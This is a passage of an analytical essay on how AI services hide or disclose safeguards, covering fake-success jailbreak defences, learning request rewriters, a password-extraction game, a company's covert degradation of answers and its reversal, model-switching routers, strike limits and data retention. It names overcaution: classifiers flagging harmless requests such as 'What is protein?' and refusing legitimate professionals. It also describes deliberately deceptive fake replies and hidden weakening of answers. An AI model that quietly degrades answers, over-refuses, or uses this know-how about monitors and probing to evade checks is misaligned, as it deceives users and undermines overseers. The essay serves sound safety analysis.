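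All of this depends on the fake replies convincing the attacker, and the experiment made that easy. By default, the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, ran the attacks, judged their success for the attacker and wrote the fake replies. It also served as the third model in ProAct, so the defence revised each fake until it satisfied a copy of the attacker's judge. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a different judge would detect the fakes. On a scale from 1 (no compliance with the harmful request) to 5 (full compliance), GPT-4.1-mini gave 100 of them an average of 4.80, and the more capable GPT-5 gave them an only slightly lower average of 4.52.

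But nobody had told either judge that fakes might exist. The four attack programs also ran with their original settings, which date from a time when apparent successes were usually real. If a large service adopted false-success replies, attackers would hear about it, and the next generation of programs would presumably check for them. The experiment measures how well the trick works on attackers who don't know about it, which is the most favourable case for the defender.

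Human attackers might detect the fake replies without being warned about them. The most common fakes were strings of symbols or code that claimed to contain the forbidden instructions in encoded form. A judge that reads the reply without decoding it may accept this. Somebody who wants to use the instructions will try to decode them and find nonsense, losing only perhaps ten minutes.

Zhao and colleagues also do not explain how they separated real successes from false ones. They take their success rates from the attack programs' reports, but a program that classifies a fake response as genuine will report a success. They must have excluded at least some false successes, since the reported rates fell so far.

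ProAct also changes two things at once. It hides the block from the attacker, and it falsely signals that the attack has succeeded. The second change seems to account for most of the effect. On AIR-Bench, Zhao and colleagues attribute an average of 69% of the successful defences to a fooled judge that ended the attack early. Covert degradation sends no such signal, so a judge may well mark its vague, weakened answers as failures, and the attack program will then continue. ProAct's results therefore don't show how well covert degradation works, even though both practices hide the block.

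The results also don't show whether terse or detailed refusals work better, because the table groups both kinds in one column. A finding that fake success beats honest refusal would be consistent with either kind working better, or with the wording making no difference.

Zhao and colleagues also combined fake replies with three other defences, using GPT-4.1-mini as the target and the two strongest attack programs. These are averages over the four benchmarks:

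| Other defence | With ordinary refusals | With false-success replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 33% |
| A reminder to the model to behave responsibly | 57% | 22% |
| A filter on requests | 61% | 25% |
| A filter on answers | 30% | 19% |

Fake replies improved every other defence, as the paper emphasises. But in the last row, a filter on answers, combined with ordinary refusals, cut attack success to 30%, slightly below the rate with fake replies and no filter. So a company that didn't want to deceive anyone could have had about the same protection by filtering its answers.

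The filter on answers generated about 2,000 extra tokens (pieces of words) for every harmless request, while ProAct generated three or four. Most requests are harmless, so the filter would add computing costs to most of the requests a system handles. Saving money may be a better reason to use fake replies than improving security.

### Honest users who receive the fake

Zhao and colleagues claim that ProAct does not affect usefulness. To test this, they ran two of the protected models on IFEval, a set of ordinary instructions such as keeping to a word limit or a format. The scores with and without ProAct were identical to two decimal places.

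ProAct could hardly have changed the IFEval results, because it acts only when the model refuses, and a model has little reason to refuse a request for a paragraph of a certain length. ProAct could hurt only people whose legitimate requests the model refuses by mistake, and IFEval contains almost no such requests. To measure that harm, the experiment would have needed questions like the pharmacist's, which sound dangerous but aren't.

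ProAct would treat her the same way as a poisoner. The model would refuse, and a second model, given only a few words such as "lethal drug dose", would write an answer that claims to be what she asked for. A string of symbols would only confuse her, but a more convincing fake would be more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found that using a more capable model to write the fakes cut attack success from 35% to 19%. Whether a service may do this to its users is an ethical question, but the claim that it leaves them no worse off is untested.

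### A defence that learns from refusals

A service can also make retries less productive without hiding anything. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put a small model in front of the protected one to rewrite every request. They trained it to turn disguised harmful requests into plain ones, which the protected model is more likely to refuse, and to make harmless requests clearer.

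The rewriter keeps learning while the service runs. Whenever the protected model refuses a request, the system treats that request as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that the model will refuse similar requests too. The attacker still sees every refusal and can learn from it, but each refusal also updates the defence and moves the limit he is trying to find further away.

An attacker who sends many near-identical requests could push such a system too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore dampen any adjustment that resembles recent ones, and they mix in old training examples so that the rewriter still handles ordinary requests properly. The damping mattered most; without it, attack success against the Llama model rose by about 11 points.

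They tested the system on three models against up to five attack programs, including PAIR and TAP. Averaged over all the combinations, with one of their three scoring methods, attack success was 83% with no defence, 51% with a fixed rewriter, and 32% with one that kept learning. Learning therefore accounted for a drop of about 19 percentage points. The absolute figures depend a good deal on the scoring method. PAIR's success against an undefended Llama model was 98% by one method and 69% by another. But by all three methods, the learning version let through fewer attacks than the fixed one.

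These rates can't be compared with ProAct's because the models, goals and scorers were different. But the result shows that a defender can remove part of the benefit of retrying while still giving honest refusals. If refusals help attackers because the safeguard stays the same while they study it, then changing the safeguard is an alternative to hiding it.

Kaneko and colleagues were more careful than Zhao and colleagues about ordinary users, mixing harmless requests in with the attacks while the system was learning. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a good human-written answer. On their version of GPT-4, perplexity was 6.8 without the defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with the learning one. Rewriting seems to have improved answers, though slightly less with the learning rewriter.

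An average over ordinary questions can still hide what happens to the few users whom the model refuses by mistake. The system recognises a refusal by looking for any of 208 stock phrases, and it cannot tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one. When the model wrongly refuses the pharmacist, the system treats her question as an attack and learns to refuse questions like it. If she then rewords her question, she may find the service stricter than before, and so may other pharmacists who ask similar questions.

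### Human attackers

The attackers in most of these experiments were programs, which don't get bored and treat their judge's output as correct. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied people instead. The security company Lakera runs an online game, Gandalf, in which players try to get a language model to reveal a secret password. For about five weeks in late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned players to different models and uses for them, and varied the order in which players faced the main defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

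The players did retry, averaging nearly eight prompts per session across 36,286 sessions, each consisting of one player's attempts at one level. People playing a game may be more persistent than someone with a passing impulse to cause harm, but less so than someone with a serious intent to.

The game told players roughly what defences they faced. At one level, for example, the description explained that a second AI model would censor any answer that revealed the password. When a separate filter blocked something, the player saw a fixed refusal message. The hardest level was still difficult even though players knew the type of defence. It combined a word filter, a second model as a checker and a long set of protective instructions. Only 3% to 6% of the players who reached it got the password, although all had already beaten each defence separately.

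That mildly supports openness, at least about which safeguards exist. The support is only mild because Pfister and colleagues never hid the descriptions from some players to see whether they did worse. The descriptions also covered the defence in general, not why a particular attempt had failed. And the game had one narrow goal, a password that was either revealed or not, while a harmful answer can be partly useful.

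The study has better evidence on limiting the number of attempts. Pfister and colleagues looked only at attacks that had got past all the defences. They calculated that ending a session after the combined defence had blocked three prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the attackers had set off three blocks before they found a prompt that no defence detected.

The 75% figure comes from recorded sessions in which players faced no such limit. Players who knew that the third block would end the session might try fewer wild ideas or open another session, so the figure is probably optimistic for a service where new accounts are easy to get. It is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding about flagged requests, because in both cases the search for a request that worked revealed the attacker before any single successful request did.

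Pfister and colleagues also found that protective instructions can make a model less useful to legitimate users in a way that a count of refusals would miss. When they gave a model such instructions, its answers to harmless questions became shorter and differed in content from those of an unprotected model, even when it refused nothing. This loss was unintended, but users would find it as hard to detect as deliberate covert degradation, and the developer might not know about it either.

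The three-block rule does more visible harm to legitimate users, and it affects some more than others. To estimate this harm, the researchers wrote 60 legitimate prompts that looked suspicious and combined them into sessions as long as the attackers'. Stricter limits cut off more of these sessions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of an ordinary user's requests and 20% of a toxicologist's, and each of them asks 20 independent questions in a day. With a limit of three blocks, the ordinary user has about a 7% chance of losing access that day, and the toxicologist has a 79% chance. She can do little to reduce that chance if the refusals don't include what triggered the filter.

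## Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguard and its reversal

None of those experiments tested covert degradation as a company would use it on paying customers. Anthropic used it in June 2026 for one kind of request to its model Claude Fable 5, and announced the day after launch that it would stop. The case is useful because Anthropic explained why it hid the filter and what it expected to gain. It doesn't show whether hiding the filter hindered attackers, because Anthropic published no comparison of how they fared against visible and invisible versions.

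On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with stricter safeguards, and Anthropic required that users' data be kept for a time. Fable 5's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user could see the switch. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in his newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

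Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. It described the arrangement on page 13 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page account of the model's tests and safeguards, and has since rewritten that passage. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, preserved the original. For work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without a notice. Anthropic named three ways of doing this:

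- It could change the text of the request before the model read it.
- It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- It could fine-tune a small number of the model's parameters so that it did worse at these tasks.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could have been much higher within those organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers are probably heavy users, which would lower the percentage, but some teams could still have been affected every day.

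Some press accounts confused the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. But Anthropic notified users of rerouting, and the hidden safeguard used no other model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the outcry to the paragraph in the system card, not to somebody catching a weakened answer. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed but did not tell users when it acted.

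### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but those terms do little to stop people willing to break them.

Anthropic made its argument about probing only when it withdrew the safeguard, in a statement that Willison reproduces. It said that a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, and that making one robust enough takes time. It could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, it said, and so launch quickly with very few false positives.

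The statement doesn't explain why probing should force a safeguard to be broad. Anthropic's later account of its cyber classifiers in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) suggests a reason. The company uses a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. The margin has to be wide if attackers can find the classifier's limit, but a narrower one, which will catch fewer honest users, may be enough if they can't.

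So Anthropic was claiming that hiding the filter would help honest users as well as hinder attackers. Hiding it would spare most honest users, but the few the filter flagged by mistake would get a worse answer with no warning.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an unannounced weak answer harms the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden safeguard flags 300 requests in a million, 200 correctly and 100 by mistake. A visible one has to flag 3,000 to catch the same 200, so it makes 2,800 mistakes. The hidden safeguard does honest users less total harm only if an unnoticed weak answer is less than 28 times as harmful as an announced switch to Opus 4.8. It may well be for someone who wanted a quick explanation, but the harm could be far above that threshold for an engineer who bases a week-long training run on a subtly bad suggestion.

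The calculation also leaves out users whom the safeguard never affects but who can't be sure of that. Any model sometimes gives poor answers about machine learning. Once people know that some of these are deliberate, they have reason to distrust the rest, and that distrust doesn't shrink proportionally when the company weakens fewer answers.

Anthropic's figures don't confirm that invisible safeguards can be narrower. Anthropic forecast that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, while the visible ones affected up to 5% of sessions. These percentages are hard to compare because one session can contain many requests, and probably far more people ask about biology and computer security than about building frontier models. The 0.03% also includes the safeguard's intended targets, so it isn't a false positive rate.

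The hidden filter's intended targets were also unusually well equipped to detect it. A company that trains language models has engineers who can time training code and compare it with what Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model writes, and they knew from the system card what to look for. An academic with one account and a small budget would have had more trouble. The concealment could therefore have worked better on bystanders than on the rivals Anthropic was worried about.

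### Objections to the secrecy and to the restriction

Critics responded within hours. Some objected to the secrecy, some to the restriction itself, and several to both. Notifying users of the restriction can address only the objection to secrecy.

Lambert objected mostly to the secrecy. He found the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He asked why it hadn't also built a classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests. He wrote that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He also worried that this could lead, for example, to a model that silently manipulates a workplace because it considers the work unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had not done this or anything like it.

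Lambert suspected that the hidden safeguard had more to do with competition than with safety, because Anthropic had been open about its filters for weapons and hacking but secretive about the one that protected its commercial lead. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Anthropic's explanation, that hiding the filter let it launch sooner with fewer mistakes, would also account for the difference, though it would have been more persuasive if the company had offered it before the outcry.

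Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a more practical objection from critics, who feared that academics would be unable to benchmark the model. If a researcher doesn't know which answers Anthropic has weakened, she can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the safeguard. An announced switch to Opus 4.8 would still spoil the test, but she would know which results to discard.

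Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, made both complaints. Goldman quotes him as calling the policy "secret sabotage" and saying it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Notifying users removes the secrecy, but the suspicion of monopolistic behaviour also applies to an open restriction.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, criticized the restriction. Because Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, he thought the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He argued that a company that wanted to slow AI development should bar itself from using its leading model for this work and let others use it. Howard doesn't want to slow AI development himself; his point was that Anthropic's policy didn't fit its stated aim. He thought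 the frontier could not advance "by definition" under his alternative, but that doesn't follow, because competitors with access to the best model might use it to build a better one. His complaint about unequal access would have been the same if Fable 5 had announced every block.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about the safeguard's effect on medical research that involves AI, such as work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work. If that was right, most of these researchers would never have encountered it, but they could not have checked while it was hidden.

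### The withdrawal

Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The next day it revised the system card and recorded the change in its changelog.

| | Original version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers, deliberately weakened | In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers. For developers who connect directly, the service blocks the request unless they have set up a fallback |
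| What the user learns | Nothing | App users see which model answered. Developers get a reason with a category |
| False positives Anthropic expected | Very few | Possibly more while it refined the classifiers |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure given |

The warning about false positives came from a spokesperson quoted by Goldman. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) explains that it prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers to launch Fable sooner, and would improve their precision afterwards.

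This is consistent with Anthropic's original reasoning. The company wanted a safeguard that was ready immediately, hard to get around and rarely wrong. It first gave up visibility to get all three, then gave up some precision instead when invisibility proved unacceptable. But Anthropic didn't publish false positive rates from before and after the change. Even those rates wouldn't have separated the effect of visibility from the effect of haste, because the company promised to start the switch that same week.

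Anthropic went straight from covertly degrading answers to telling users the category of a block, when it could have stopped at a uniform refusal. Critics wanted to know when the safeguard was limiting the model's answers, and a terse notice would have been enough for that. None of their main objections to secrecy was about a lack of detail. The episode is evidence of how users react to hidden filtering, but very weak evidence of how they react when a company withholds only its reasons.

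The notice also did not satisfy everyone who had complained. Willison welcomed it but wrote that Anthropic should drop this category of restriction entirely. Lambert added a note to his essay crediting the company with a quick change that addressed a key concern, but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Users who get a notice when a visible safeguard acts still can't be sure that there are no hidden ones.

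### What the model reported

Anthropic studies whether its models might have welfare, and it kept the revised card's section on the first version of the safeguard. Early prototypes led to repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic then monitored signs of distress in the model's output and internals, and found no increase with the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard.

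Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised concerns, which the section does not list. Anthropic considers the central ones to have been resolved by launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible replacement but still expresses some concerns about it.

It's hard to know how much weight these reports deserve. According to the same card, Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asks Anthropic to check them against evidence of its internal states. Whatever one thinks about model welfare, the prototypes matter in practice because weakening a model from the inside can disrupt its reasoning in ways its developer did not intend. A user might notice repeated failures in reasoning, so a hidden safeguard has to make answers worse without making them seem strange.

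### The visible cyber safeguard and the June suspension

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard was visible from the start, and Anthropic gave it a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that its new safeguards were stricter than ideal. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5. Some of those tasks may have involved security, so some of the switches may have been correct. The biology safeguard was at least as sensitive. The day after launch, Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?"

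Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. On June 12, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

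Anthropic considers the bypass minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had got into the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous capabilities behind it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models if they had the report.

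The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. When the safeguard blocks a request, users still see a notice, and Opus 4.8 still answers the request.

Anthropic's account does not show that the notices helped the Amazon researchers. The company does not report how many attempts they made, what they saw after each one, or whether they changed their approach in response. The notices may have helped, but even without them the researchers could have judged the answers by checking whether the model had found any vulnerabilities and whether its demonstration worked.

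Anthropic's decision to keep the notices is only weak evidence that it thought them harmless. It had apologised for a hidden safeguard less than three weeks earlier, so hiding another would have been difficult whatever its engineers believed. The increase in false positives is also weak evidence that a visible safeguard has to be broad, because Anthropic would presumably have had to broaden a hidden safeguard too if it had let the same requests through.

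Anthropic also invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Notices probably make this work easier, because a tester who can't tell a blocked request from a poor answer will have trouble knowing whether she has found a gap.

### Narrower safeguards that stayed visible

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's claim that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

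The visible fallback remained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a cyber safeguard with two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. When it blocks, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. For biology, Anthropic had by August moved Fable 5's fallback to the newer Opus 5, so a flagged user now gets a better substitute than in June. The summary and introduction of the 5.1 card discuss biology and cybersecurity but not the safeguard on language-model development, so it is unclear from them whether Anthropic has narrowed that one as well.

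These reductions made Anthropic's visible safeguards much narrower in under three months, yet in the company's internal test, Fable 5.1 resisted a simulated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Much of the breadth at launch therefore seems to have come from lack of time. This supports one half of Anthropic's original argument, that robust visible safeguards take time to get right, and weakens any suggestion that they must stay as broad as they were in June. The figures don't show whether a hidden safeguard would have become narrower still over the same months.

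The cyber figure also overstates how much accuracy improved, because Anthropic changed what it was trying to block. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers. Anthropic may now permit some of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. It still keeps a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

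Outside testers found no general way around Fable 5.1's safeguard in thousands of attempts, even though they presumably saw its refusals. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours of testing but did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers ended up with an exploit in four sessions, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Anthropic hired both firms, and a determined attacker could spend far longer.

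Anthropic's internal test comes closest to measuring how much block notices help an attacker. An automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the protected model to complete a harmful task in a sealed environment, and it is told whenever the safeguard blocks a request. A program then checks whether the attacker succeeded. Anthropic ran this test eight times per model, always with the notices on. If it also ran the test with silently weakened responses to flagged requests instead of blocks, the difference in success rates would show how much the notices help.

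## Other live services: what they disclose and how else they limit probing

Anthropic deliberately hid its safeguard and explained why when it withdrew it. In the nine months before the withdrawal, OpenAI had twice switched users to a different model without clear notice, once in ChatGPT and once in its programming tool Codex. OpenAI did not claim in either case that not telling users would hinder attackers.

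### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI expected reasoning models to be more helpful in these conversations because they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests. The models had also resisted adversarial prompts better, but OpenAI presented the change as help for people in crisis.

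Users noticed OpenAI's safety router before the company disclosed it. In the self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, lex-au reports that an investigation posted on X on September 27 found ChatGPT passing prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He wrote that it might switch models for single messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that this trigger was broader than acute distress.

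Users who didn't ask which model had answered saw an ordinary reply, so for most people the router belongs at the first level of disclosure. The term "covert degradation" fits poorly, though, because OpenAI meant the substitute model to serve the user better. Asking revealed which model had answered, but not what in the message had triggered the switch. Users would ask only if they already suspected a switch, and The Decoder observed that most ChatGPT users never explore the different models at all.

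TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described paying users who objected to being switched from their chosen model whenever a topic became emotionally or legally sensitive. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber still suspected a bug after customer support said a safety test was responsible.

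In October, OpenAI began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead, but ChatGPT still named the model only when a user asked, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. OpenAI had also updated its default model on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) credits work with more than 170 mental health experts for a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory answers, but that figure measures the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of the router.

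Neither the September post nor Turley's statement includes an estimate of how many switches are mistaken, or a reason for telling users about a switch only when they ask. OpenAI may have thought a notice during a conversation about suicide would feel like a rejection, but it did not give that reason.

### Suspected cyberattacks in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which ties extra safeguards to dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, classifiers checked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

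At first, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice when this happened. OpenAI promised notices in all its other programs "in the next few days". Until then, users of those programs could discover the switch only by checking technical logs, which named the model that had responded. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a subscriber says he had been working with Codex since the morning of February 12 when it suddenly became slower and felt different. He turned on the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was responding. According to a later comment, the problem returned even though the user had verified his identity with OpenAI.

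The help page gives no reason for the missing notices. It lists them with the policies and classifiers that OpenAI was still refining, so the company probably launched the safeguard before the notices were ready. Withholding the notices would have been a poor security measure, because an attacker who read the page knew about the rerouting and where to look for it.

OpenAI expected the safeguard to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no false positive rate. In the model's system card, it reported how its monitor performed on a deliberately difficult test set, which included borderline requests and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Recall is the share of dangerous items that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that were dangerous.

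| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the answers it flagged were therefore permissible. OpenAI accepted this error rate to catch more dangerous answers. The rate in live use could be quite different, because ordinary traffic contains many more easy cases and far fewer dangerous ones.

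By April, users did get notices. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a programmer's guide to the safeguard, describes one for rerouted requests and a banner for people with "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". These notices disclosed the fallback and the category of concern, but users still had to guess the cause, and they compared their guesses in public. Vaughan compiled a table of likely triggers from bug reports on Codex's public issue tracker, including one from a user tidying the interface of his own program and another from an entrant in a machine-learning competition.

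These causes are inferences, and some are probably wrong. But if honest users respond to a terse notice by pooling their experiences, attackers can read the results without doing the work themselves. A company that withholds reasons has to expect some pooling, much as the German credit scorer SCHUFA had to expect volunteers to pool their scores.

### What a blocked user or developer receives

OpenAI's current developer service discloses the category too. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a developer whose traffic looks suspicious gets the error code "cyber_policy". According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returned a category and a severity level.

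| Service | What it returns | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sensitive conversations (October 2025) | Another model's answer; the model's name if the user asks | 1, or 3 for those who ask |
| Codex (April 2026) | A notice of the switch; after repeated flags, a banner about cybersecurity | 3 to 4 |
| OpenAI's developer service | An error code for cybersecurity | 4 |
| Claude apps, for Fable 5 | A notice that another model has answered | 3 |
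| Anthropic's developer service | A category and a generic explanation, both empty if no category fits | 3 to 4 |
| Google's developer service | A code, and whether Google stopped the prompt or the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Azure OpenAI (2025) | A category and a severity level | 4, plus a probing signal |

None of these replies includes a specific reason. The severity level may be more useful to an attacker than a short reason would be, because it shows him how close a request is to getting past the filter. If he changes a request and its level drops from "high" to "medium", he knows the change helped. Microsoft included the level for an ordinary commercial reason, since its customers could choose how severe a text had to be before the filter blocked it.

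The developer services also weaken the case for withholding refusal categories from app users. Suppose the pharmacist's hospital has an app built on one of these models, and the app replaces every error with "Sorry, I can't help with that." Someone who wants the category can open a developer account, send the same question to the same model and read the code it returns. The pharmacist is unlikely to do that between patients, so hiding the category mainly affects her.

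This shortcut does not always work. An app may add its own instructions or filters, and OpenAI's safeguards for developers differ from those in Codex, so a result from the developer service may not hold in the app. A company can also restrict the developer service. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without full developer access, which would have let people automate the model at scale. This restriction made automated probing harder, but it also kept out legitimate businesses that wanted to build on the model.

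### Limiting the number of failures

A service can tell attackers plainly that it has blocked them and still hinder their search for a jailbreak, if every block brings the account closer to losing access. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that knowing only whether a request was blocked can be enough to defeat strong classifiers. Its test of GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates how much the threat of losing access could achieve. In about ten hours of attacking the model with its monitor switched on, the Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. The method was unreliable, succeeding on 77.8% of the test requests when the Institute could try each one up to 200 times.

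If every try has the same chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)^200 = 0.778, so p ≈ 0.75%.

An attacker limited to ten tries would succeed about 7% of the time. The real requests surely differed in difficulty, and a limit on tries would do little against those that succeed early. For the rest, the attacker's success depends mostly on being able to keep trying after failures.

The simplest limit is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account can send in an hour, regardless of content. It suits a login page better than a coding assistant, which may call the model hundreds of times during one task. A cap low enough to prevent an attacker's 200 tries would also stop a programmer's work. Counting only flagged requests avoids this problem, except for programmers whose work the classifier tends to flag by mistake.

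In OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model rates how dangerous the content is. Flagged sessions go to further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, to human reviewers. OpenAI counts strikes against the account and may warn the user, restrict the account to less capable models, or suspend or ban it.

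Flagging conversations can harm users' privacy because strangers may read them, and the precision figures suggest that many of these conversations would be innocent. OpenAI acknowledges that false positives also create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the discovery of real attackers.

Counting suspicious requests before blocking also changes what an attacker learns from a block. OpenAI's documentation says that most developers temporarily lose access if their suspicious activity passes a threshold. The error names the category, but the attacker can't tell which of his earlier requests counted. An honest security engineer can't tell either, although she can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends.

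For customers with "zero data retention", whose traffic it does not store, OpenAI also checks and blocks requests one at a time, presumably because it cannot examine patterns later. Not storing traffic gives these customers more privacy, but blocking individual requests would give an attacker among them more precise feedback about what gets blocked.

An attacker with many accounts can undo much of a limit's benefit. In the example above, 20 accounts with ten tries each restore the 200 tries and the 78% success rate. How well the limit works then depends on how expensive the company can make new accounts, or how well it can recognise that one person controls all 20.

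Apps complicate this further, because thousands of people may reach the model through one developer's account. OpenAI asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each user's requests so that, after warnings and human review, it can suspend one person instead of the whole organisation. A dishonest developer could presumably use a new identifier for every request, so OpenAI still has to monitor the organisation's requests as a whole, and it reserves the right to cut the organisation off.

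Bans have the same weakness. OpenAI lists banned users who return under new identities among its remaining risks. Attackers can also move to other services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so each company may see only a few of the failures that would identify an attacker.

### Keeping records

Stored requests can help a company detect an attacker who uses multiple accounts. Ten failed attempts on one account may look like an honest user's frustration, but if 20 accounts send close variants of the same request, the company can compare the stored text.

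Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it launched Claude Fable 5 with compulsory 30-day data retention. The rule covers all traffic on that model, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic wanted the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. Stored traffic gives the company another way to find these mistakes, since people who get a weak or terse answer often won't report it.

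Anthropic promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything except safety. It said it would log every time a person looked at the data and delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". These protections reduce the drawbacks of storing data but don't remove them. A hospital whose contracts forbid outside storage of patient records might be unable to use Fable 5 at all, even if its questions are harmless. The time limit also helps attackers who spread their requests over a longer period, because Anthropic can't compare new requests with ones it has already deleted.

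Data retention affects everyone who uses the model, including the great majority whose requests are never blocked, while a vague refusal affects only the people who receive one. A user who cares about confidentiality might reasonably prefer an occasional unexplained refusal to having their data retained.

### Verifying professionals

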